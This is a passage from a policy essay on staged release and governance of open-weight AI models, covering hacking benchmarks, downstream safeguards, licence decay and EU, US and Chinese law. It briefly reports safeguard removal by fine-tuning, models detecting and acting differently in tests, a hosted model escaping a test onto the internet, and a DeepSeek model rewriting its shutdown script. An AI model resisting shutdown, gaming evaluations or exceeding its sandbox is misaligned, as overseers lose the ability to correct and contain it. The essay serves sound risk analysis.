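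Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but the delay was short. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI published the weights on 28 August.

Caution was justified because the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", according to the *GLM-5.3* card, although Z.AI had deliberately trained it to find software flaws. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly more than the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was weaker than both at exploiting flaws, scoring 54.4 on ExploitBench against their 78.0 and 76.5. No model on the card besides these three scored above 40 on that test, so the release substantially increased what people could do with an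 open model.

The delay gave partners a head start, but it is hard to tell how much safer the public release was as a result. The card includes many capability scores but no safety evaluation results, and it does not specify what result would have kept the weights private. Z.AI also announced the length of the delay before it had finished the tests. It might still have withheld the weights after a bad result, but a promised date makes that harder. Under the framework's standard, full publication is appropriate only if the risk remains acceptable after attackers modify the model.

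Z.AI's licence requires only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This may prevent careless hosting on a large scale, but a criminal who runs the model privately can ignore it. The model's size is probably a greater obstacle for criminals. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gave the minimum as 217 GB and described the hardware requirement as severe. Within weeks, however, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions made to run on less powerful machines.

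### What each stage should accomplish

Holding the weights back is more useful if each stage has a purpose. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American company founded by Mira Murati, describes several stages that a developer could use before publication. At each stage, the company proposes to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It does not treat the stages as a fixed sequence that must end in public weights.

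| Stage | What it can accomplish |
|---|---|
| Early use by trusted defenders | They find weaknesses in important software and repair them before attackers have the model |
| Fine-tuning by vetted defenders on the developer's servers | They build tools that detect or block attacks |
| Access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers | They study how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model can become |
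| Monitored use by the public | The developer sees how people try to misuse it |

Fine-tuning on the developer's servers offers many of the benefits of open weights, since customers can adapt the model with their own data. It allows more serious misuse than ordinary access does, but the developer can monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. Even so, the stage lets a developer learn what happens when strangers modify the model, while the developer can still stop them.

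The company did not need every stage for its first model, Inkling. It published the full weights when it introduced the model on 15 July 2026, but held back those of a smaller version until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI, for example, looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions remained comparable to existing open models, and the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

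Its fine-tuning aimed to remove refusals. OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss by also training the model to be better at dangerous tasks. Testing a model with only its refusals removed may be enough if it is well behind the frontier, but the rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows that such a model may still be far from the most dangerous version someone could make.

Thinking Machines admits it has not settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should halt it. These are the hardest parts of staged release. A developer under commercial pressure can always describe an ambiguous result as good enough. Staged release would be more convincing if the developer published the conditions first and let outsiders check whether the model met them.

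### What waiting is worth

An example with hypothetical figures shows when staging is worth the delay. Suppose that publishing a model immediately brings benefits worth 100 but carries a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and causes an irreversible loss, L. The expected value of immediate release is then 100 − 0.1L.

Staging delays the benefits and reduces them to 90, but it reveals 80% of dangerous models, which the developer then keeps private. Out of every 100 models, 10 are dangerous, staging catches 8, and the developer publishes the other 92. The expected benefit is 92% of 90, or 82.8. The developer still publishes two dangerous models, so staging is worth 82.8 − 0.02L.

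Staging is better than immediate release if the loss, L, is more than 215. With a loss of 100, immediate release is worth 90 and staging 80.8. With a loss of 500, immediate release is worth 50 and staging 72.8. If the loss exceeds 4,140, even staging has negative value, and the developer should keep the weights private however well the tests go, unless it can find better tests or safeguards.

The threshold changes with the quality of the tests and the cost of the delay.

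| Change to the illustration | Staging is better if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 215 |
| Staging catches 50% of dangerous models | 290 |
| Staging catches 20% of dangerous models | 590 |
| Staging also withholds 10% of safe models | 316 |
| Delay reduces the benefits to 80 | 330 |
| Early access for defenders halves the loss from dangerous models that staging misses | 191 |

Nobody knows what share of dangerous models real tests catch. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly detect tests,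 so they may behave differently in tests than in use. A developer whose tests find no danger should therefore allow for what they could have missed.

If staging catches nothing and defenders don't use the extra time, the delay is a net loss of 10. Models also improve little in two weeks. If the length of hacking tasks they can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by only about 7% in that time. The delay is therefore useful mainly for what testers and defenders do during it.

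False alarms deprive people of safe models. In the illustration, wrongly withholding a tenth of them raises the threshold from 215 to 316. The increase probably overstates the harm, because it treats every withheld model as lost for good. A developer can investigate a false alarm and publish the model a few months later.

Delay can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading American models prevented them from helping. Z.AI reports that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Selected partners can do this work during a staged release, but a small company or a volunteer who maintains free software may have to wait, because early-access programmes tend to favour organisations the developer already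 knows.

A stronger objection to staging is that attackers may soon have similar abilities anyway. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western intelligence agencies that powerful hacking tools can no longer be confined to well-meaning people. In the illustration, if half the loss would happen anyway through a rival's model, staging would be worthwhile only if the total loss exceeded 430. But CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggest that the best open models still lacked important abilities in mid-2026, so the first developer to release an open model with those abilities cannot assume that its decision makes no difference.

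Defenders also need time to distribute their fixes. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The fixes were already public in Firefox's code, and each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop. Early access can help a software company find and fix a flaw, but its users remain exposed until they have the update.

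## What downstream actors can still prevent

After a developer publishes a model's weights, others can still prevent some of the harm the model might do. Some of them handle the weights, including hosting platforms, people who modify the model, product builders and cloud providers. Others can help even if they never handle the weights. For example, a browser maker can protect its users from attacks, and a company that sells made-to-order DNA can refuse to supply an attacker. How much a developer can leave to each of these actors depends on what that actor can see and stop, and on who can get around it.

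| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop | Who avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Uploaded files, their descriptions and the accounts behind them | New uploads to its site and downloads from it | Anyone who already has a copy or finds one elsewhere |
| Modifier | Its own changes and their effect on the model | Publication of a version that its changes made more dangerous | Anyone who uses a different version |
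| Product builder | Requests, answers and actions inside its product | Access to data and tools, and actions without human approval | Anyone who runs the weights outside the product |
| Cloud provider | Customers' accounts and computing use, and their requests if it runs the model for them | Service to customers who break its rules | Anyone with suitable hardware or another provider |
| Software company | Flaws in its own products and reports of attacks | Attacks that rely on flaws it has fixed | Attackers who find systems without the fix |
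| DNA supplier | The sequence a customer orders and who the customer is | Delivery of a dangerous order | Buyers who find a supplier that doesn't check |

### Hosting platforms

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that when users flag a model as high risk, the site considers showing it less prominently, asking for an access check, asking the uploader to make it private, or disabling access. An access check may require no more than agreeing to a use policy, as with the Swiss model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The record of that agreement could help in a later dispute, but the requirement doesn't stop people who agree dishonestly.

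Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems or break into them, but it seems to enforce this rule unevenly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags advertising that their safeguards had been removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking. It left up similar models, including some from the same uploader, and did not explain why. Deciding which models to remove is hard because a model without refusals may be useful to a security team as well as to a criminal.

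Some dangerous models are easier to recognise. The research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven made fake nude pictures even though the testers did not try to bypass any safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Hugging Face could have run a similar test itself.

Removing a model from one site may only move it to another. 404 Media reported that when the image-model site Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, users organised to save them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Language models also outlast removal. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs found that models stripped of their safeguards had each been repackaged by other people 2.4 times on average.

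Takedowns still make misuse less convenient. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model of its safeguards themselves, but he sees offering stripped models to everyone as different. A platform could go further and review models before hosting them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on a 2024 workshop held with GitHub, warns that such reviews work poorly for rapidly changing projects and could turn a neutral host into a publisher. It also points out that a platform's rules depend on user accounts, so they govern uploaders much better than downloaders.

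### Modifiers

A developer's safety tests apply only to the version it tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a modified version might fail the same tests, and that nothing requires anyone to repeat them before people use it. The original developer could not retest every modified version itself. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

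The modifier is better placed to prevent harm because it knows what it changed. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails can send the same harmful requests to the model before and after training. If the new version refuses far fewer of them, the company can repair it or keep it private. Standard tests miss some accidental damage, so the company should also test requests that resemble its customers' use.

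Retesting a modified model does not stop someone who wants to make it more dangerous. Stokel-Walker describes an uploader who had tested a model stripped of its safeguards and advertised that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

### Product builders and cloud providers

A product builder can limit the damage from a bad answer even if the model is unsafe. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, gives examples in *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026). A model may write a command to erase a database, but the command can run only if the surrounding software and the database both permit it. If a model proposes deleting an article, the website's software determines whether the model has permission, whether anyone can undo the deletion and whether a log records it.

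These controls can prevent mistakes that nobody foresaw, because they restrict what the model can do whatever the reason for its answer. Human approval is less dependable if staff must approve hundreds of actions a day and stop reading them. Logs help only after a mistake, when the builder can use them to find the cause and prevent another. A criminal who builds a private hacking tool from the same weights will leave out the approval step and give the model every permission it can use.

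Partnership on AI notes that a cloud provider that runs the model for its customers can monitor requests and enforce its terms, much as the developer of a hosted model does. A provider that just rents out machines may know only who pays and how much computing they use. If it monitored more closely, a hospital that chose open weights to keep its records confidential would lose that confidentiality.

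Customers can also change providers. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Willison (2026). If one closes an abuser's account, the abuser can try the other six. Cloud controls therefore work better if providers share warnings about serious abuse. They work best for models too large to run anywhere else.

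### Conditions that disappear along the way

A licence that prohibits particular uses can guide later users only if everyone who modifies the model passes on the conditions, and nothing in the weights forces them to do so.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often the conditions disappear. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links between a model and another model made from it. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions through up to ten steps of modification, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression. They used a program to search the licences for signs of restrictions. In a test on 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model, the program found 91%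 of those with restrictions, and 96% of the licences it flagged had them.

Xu and colleagues found that public evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps from the original model. At that rate, about a fifth remains after three steps. They also checked whether an outsider could tell from public records which conditions applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% of those seven steps away, although the share did not fall steadily in between. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", the point by which at least 80% of descendants lack enough public evidence to show which conditions apply.

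Licence conditions lasted longer among Python software packages. On a scale where 1 is the strictest licence, packages two steps down the dependency chain from strictly licensed ones averaged 0.42, and the averages over the next three steps were between 0.30 and 0.42. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to software packages listing their dependencies in a form that other programs can read. The comparison is only suggestive, because these licences require people to share their code and do not prohibit harmful uses.

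A platform could do better by requiring a declaration for every model and treating unclear cases as restricted. In simulations, this moved the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and about 20 at 75%. In the same simulations, automatically copying conditions from parent models made no difference if the platform repaired fewer than half of the missing licences, because many models had no ancestor with a clear licence to copy.

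These results cover only what people can see, and a legal obligation may survive after its label disappears. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models two or more modifications from the original received only 7% of downloads, so the losses in the first step or two matter more in practice than the seven-step horizon.

Other studies found large losses at these early steps. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports that about 10% of parent models had no licence, compared with 26% of the models fine-tuned from them. In another 8% of cases, the person fine-tuning the model replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Licences written for AI, which often prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application.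 An application's label may describe only its own code, so the model's conditions probably still apply more often than this figure suggests, but a user would not learn of them from the label.

Even people who know about a license condition may ignore it. The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report on ChatBIT, a tool that six Chinese researchers built on one of Meta's Llama models to gather and process intelligence. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese military's main research academy. *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, in The Decoder, reports Meta's statement that its terms prohibit military use, while Mobile World Live reports that the company denies that the tool had military applications. Meta could find out about ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper on it, but a group that publishes nothing would be much harder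 to discover.

A licence is difficult to enforce even when the developer knows who broke its terms. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence, and the rights holder may have no practical way to sue a foreign military institute. A licence is more useful against a company with customers and assets in the rights holder's country, because that company has a reason to follow the terms or choose a different model.

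### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that a detector can recognise. In text, a program usually adds the pattern by slightly changing the model's word choices. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave that program out. Partnership on AI judged that developers could not yet build a watermark directly into a language model's weights. Tse and colleagues describe newer methods that put identifying signals in the released model, but consider them harder to sustain in open weights than in hosted models.

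A fingerprint identifies the model instead of its output. An investigator can use it to show that an apparently new model came from a known one. This could help a platform find renamed copies of a model it had removed, or help a victim prove which developer's model an attacker had modified. UK AISI compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It expects the main obstacle to be getting distribution platforms to adopt them.

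Neither method identifies the person who used the model. Checking a fingerprint also requires some access to the suspect model, which investigators may not get if an attacker keeps it on a private machine. Most of these methods help people respond after harm has begun, although fear of being traced may deter some users who have something to lose.

### Defences that do not depend on the weights

A person can't avoid software updates or checks on DNA orders just by running the model in private, which is an advantage over every control discussed so far. AI Frontiers gives other examples, such as banks that block suspicious payments and fertiliser sellers that control the ingredients of explosives.

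According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. A browser with the relevant fix is safe from those attacks no matter who runs the model, but some old machines no longer receive updates.

For biological weapons, a DNA supplier can compare an order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check whether the buyer has a legitimate reason for it. This screening adds a practical obstacle for someone who has obtained instructions from a model, but it doesn't help if the buyer finds a careless supplier or doesn't need to order DNA.

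Outside defenders can do little to prevent some harms. A fake sexual image of a child is already harmful when someone makes it, so a social media company can only limit how far it spreads.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Buytaert argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The developer controls training, testing and release; the platform controls what it checks and displays; the product builder controls permissions; and the user controls whether to deliberately misuse the model. Several parties may share responsibility for the same harm. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where separate rules apply to carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

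Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only if there is clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or distribution channel. Buytaert uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparable damage to society, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached this level, but thought one eventually would. Buytaert also concedes that the release of such a model could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control".

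AI Frontiers reaches a similar conclusion by considering the harms of too much caution. It argues that if the most capable models are always closed, everyone else will depend on a few companies whose systems they cannot inspect or adapt. It also argues that uncertain liability for other people's modifications puts open developers at a disadvantage, since closed developers can control how people use their models. It would allow open models by default, even when speculative forecasts predict harm, and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

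Both arguments are persuasive for accidents and ordinary misuse. If a shop's chatbot gives customers the wrong refund, the shop can correct the error more easily than the developer could. Blocking the model would deprive everyone else of it to solve a problem the shop can handle.

Downstream safeguards are much weaker against a determined private user. Platforms, product builders and cloud providers have no control over a criminal who writes malicious software with a private copy, and the criminal can ignore the licence and turn off any watermark. Unless the developer limited the model's abilities before release, the main remaining protection is the security of the victim's computer.

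The criminal controls the misuse, but control prevents harm only if the person who has it is willing to stop the misuse. Under Buytaert's principle, the developer is also fully responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. The principle therefore supports strong precautions before release, even though Buytaert uses it to argue against most bans.

The demand for clear evidence is most convincing when a government wants to prohibit a release. A developer needs much less evidence to justify running another test or delaying for a month, because those precautions are less burdensome and easier to reverse. AI Frontiers accepts part of this argument. If necessary, it would require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release and record the reasons for their decision.

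Its case also relied on the assessment that, as of August 2025, even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is no longer a safe assumption for hacking, given what GLM-5.3 can do. The evidence about catastrophic harm remains less certain, but waiting for proof from actual misuse would mean acting only after the weights had spread.

### What the developer can still do

A developer can still reduce harm after release by publishing warnings, offering corrected versions and sharing what it learns about misuse. If it kept a list of people who downloaded the model, it could contact them directly but would miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also suggest shared early-warning and incident-response systems, so that a platform or another developer can pass on a problem it notices.

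Buytaert writes that Drupal's security team keeps a flaw private while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells website owners to install it. Owners have good reason to install it because their own sites are at risk. With an AI model, the person who must install the new version is often not the person in danger. A responsible product builder may switch after a warning, but the new version might cost money to test or break part of the product. Someone who uses the old version to attack other people has a strong reason to keep it.

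Helping defenders can protect people even if an attacker never updates the model. If the developer discovers that its model can exploit a flaw in a common browser, it can show the browser company how the attack works and help test a fix, which protects everyone who installs it.

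## How current law divides duties between developers and those who use the weights

Statutes can require precautions before anyone downloads the weights, whereas negligence law judges a release only after someone has suffered harm. The European Union, California, New York and China have adopted rules or guidance that cover open-weight models. They differ on what a developer must do before release, what duties it still has afterwards, and who takes on those duties when someone modifies the model.

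### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and offer them in the Union. Since August 2025, a provider of a new model has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build products with the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider that publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

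Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the exemption does not cover models whose licences allow only research or add conditions for companies with many users. Z.AI requires very large companies to pass a security review, which might disqualify GLM-5.3 on similar grounds.

A free licence does not excuse a developer whose model poses "systemic risk", meaning its abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, possibly months before release. It must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

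The computing power used in training is an imperfect guide to a model's danger. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold even if the published file contains a trillion parameters. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, but it may not notice the model until after release.

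The Act does not explain how to test a model that anyone can alter. A code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025 comes closer. Developers that sign it promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. A developer that applied this seriously could not rely on refusal training alone before an open release. The code also suggests, for example, keeping the weights private at first and widening access gradually. But signing is voluntary, and Meta, a leading American publisher of open weights at the time, declined.

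The code sensibly ends the duty to protect the weights from theft once the developer has published them. The Commission's enforcement powers are less suited to open models. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but no provider can recall published weights.

According to the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. FAR.AI needed only 51 example requests to remove a model's refusals, so someone could strip a systemic-risk model of its safeguards while staying far below the threshold. The rule works for a company that builds a substantially new model on top of an old one, but it doesn't cover the people who can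 add the most danger for the least money, so the original developer has to plan for them.

A separate rule depends on purpose rather than computing power. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The provider's duties then fall on the business that knows how it will use the model.

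### Europe's new product liability rules

The AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation, but the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harms caused by defects, including death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Victims do not have to prove negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so GLM-5.3, which Z.AI published in August, remains under the old rules.

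The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This will usually exempt a hobbyist who gives away a model, but it may not exempt a company that publishes weights to attract customers to a paid service. Courts have yet to decide how close the commercial connection must be. If a manufacturer builds a non-commercial model into a product it sells, an injured customer can sue the manufacturer but not the people who donated the model. A developer might also argue that weights alone are not a product, because the Directive's preamble excludes information and mere source code.

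A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect results from something still within its control, such as an update, the lack of a safety update or a substantial modification. Under the Directive, control includes authorising or consenting to a modification and being able to supply updates.

This definition is hard to apply to open weights. A developer can in one sense supply updates, because it can post a corrected file, but it cannot make anyone install them. The preamble suggests that a manufacturer is not liable when an owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied. A developer that discovers a flaw and says nothing would therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that publishes a correction, even if nobody downloads it.

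A victim could also argue that an open licence amounts to consent to every modification. That reading would make the developer responsible for changes it never saw. It would also undermine the Directive's rule that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer. Courts will probably need to distinguish general permission to make changes from approval of a particular change.

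In the earlier illustration, a developer left out a worthwhile safeguard when it had to pay only half the damages. The Directive avoids this problem because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim, though the manufacturer can seek reimbursement from that party. The victim must still prove that the product was defective, which courts judge by the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. That standard is likely to help a patient injured by a faulty medical app more than the victim of a criminal who deliberately removed a model's refusals.

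### California, New York and the bill that failed

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as offering the model through an API. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller developers have to publish only a more basic report.

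The timing of these duties suits open weights, but the duties require little. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. A developer could truthfully report a serious danger and still publish the weights if its framework allowed the release. The law does give outsiders a record of what the developer knew, which could later help a victim prove negligence.

After release, the developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face imminent danger. The developer of an open model has to wait for someone to tell it about such incidents, unlike a developer that hosts its model and can find them in its own logs. Someone who modifies a model takes on these duties only if their own training reaches 10²⁶ operations, so almost all fine-tuning falls outside the law.

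New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, though developers have only 72 hours to report incidents. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, which was the part of the law most useful for an irreversible release.

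California legislators had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Both duties extended to derivatives, including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and lightly fine-tuned versions. A fine-tuner would have become the responsible developer only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million.

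The bill fit the way people misuse open weights better than the European threshold did, because it expressly required developers to consider cheap modifications before release. That was demanding, since nobody can foresee every derivative. But the standard was reasonable care, so a developer would not have broken the law just because a stranger found a new way to alter its model.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down. After critics of early drafts said that no publisher of open weights could comply, legislators limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. This made compliance possible, but publishing the weights would then release the developer from most of the duty. To keep this from becoming a loophole, the bill relied on developers taking reasonable care before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024,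 objecting that it singled out the largest models with too little regard for where people would use them.

### A federal review without open models

The federal government has disclosed little about its voluntary safety review for powerful models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, after a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. The campaign mainly aimed to stop officials from restricting Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that a ban would be a mistake but thinks the exemption from review goes too far.

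MacCarthy's best example involves two versions of a Meta model. During a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. In August 2026, Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to review Muse Spark 1.1 but exempt 1.2, because Meta could switch off only the hosted model.

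Supporters of the exemption argue that a review would be pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. This is true but understates the difference, since the company hosting a closed model can still watch for abuse and stop it. A better answer is that reviewers should test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so that the results remain relevant if users remove those safeguards.

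In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on open models, measure how far they lagged behind closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if necessary. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released models with dangerous abilities. A review that leaves out open models makes such a delay more likely.

### China's guidance and its draft export rules

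The standards committee TC260 published China's latest national guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. It identifies the risk that others may remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and the developer's inability to repair every copy, the two weaknesses that matter most here. It also criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to check. An earlier edition had responded to the worldwide spread of open models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

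TC260's framework calls for separate responsibilities for those who develop models, provide services and use the systems, with safety guidelines for each stage. Developers therefore don't have to supervise how other people run a model on their own computers. The framework also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models, according to a television programme transcribed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). It is non-binding guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed on the programme, expects regulators to use it as a yardstick.

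China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, mainly impose duties on companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Someone who downloads weights and builds a public chatbot there takes on those duties. The developer may have them too if it runs its own chatbot, but the rules do not target the publication of weights in itself.

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft export catalogue that lists 23 AI technologies and would add a check before release. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft would also ban exports of AI for generating malicious code and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

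According to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the Chinese government would automatically approve open-source exports of AI technology almost as soon as the exporter declared them. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The controls would cover installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, but not selling access through an API.

Public consultation closed on 15 November. 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) explains that, until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before transferring any listed technology. Registration gives officials advance notice, but an automatic licence does not require anyone to test the model. The draft therefore requires a formal step before transfer but no substantive check, though officials could make it stricter by withdrawing the automatic approval.

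Some signs suggest that China may become less open. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes a report that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options reportedly included barring public release. In October, CNAS described the draft catalogue as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* also cites a prediction that companies won't be able to afford to train expensive models and give them away.

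Even so, the evidence suggests that Beijing will restrict only some models. The Jamestown Foundation expects it to settle on a tiered system that allows the free release of basic models, requires review of frontier models before release, and keeps the most sensitive models in China. Webster noted in August that open releases had continued despite speculation since January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force companies to close their models.

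DeepSeek's policy of assessing open weights separately from its online service, published on 3 December 2026, fits this pattern. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights. Before approving an open release, it will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. A week earlier, outside testers had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. DeepSeek's approval process is stricter than anything the draft catalogue would require, but the company can change it at will.

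### Duties that fit an irreversible release

The AI Act requires the most substantial precautions before release of any law in force, but only for models with systemic risk. SB 1047 would have gone further by covering derivatives that are cheap to make. California and New York mainly require disclosure. All of them also impose some duties after release that a developer can fully perform only while it hosts the model.

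| Rule | Before release | After release | When a modifier takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Test the model and reduce its risks | Report incidents; withdraw or recall if ordered | After using more than a third of the original computing power |
| Product Liability Directive | No set procedure, but liability for defects present at release | Liability for defects still within the manufacturer's control | After a substantial modification outside that control, if they supply the result |
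| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish a risk framework and assessments | Report incidents | Only if their own training is on a frontier scale |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care and withhold unreasonably dangerous models | Shut down copies the developer controls | After fine-tuning on a very large scale |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Follow safety guidelines for developers | Follow guidelines for operators and users | Responsibilities depend on each party's role |
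| China's draft export catalogue | Declare the release and receive automatic approval | None once the technology is public | No special rule for modifiers |

Incident reporting is still worth requiring after an open release, because a developer may hear of misuse from researchers or the press and can pass on what it knows about the model. A duty to recall the weights or shut down every copy is no substitute for care before release, because the developer gives up the power to do either when it publishes the weights.

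### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

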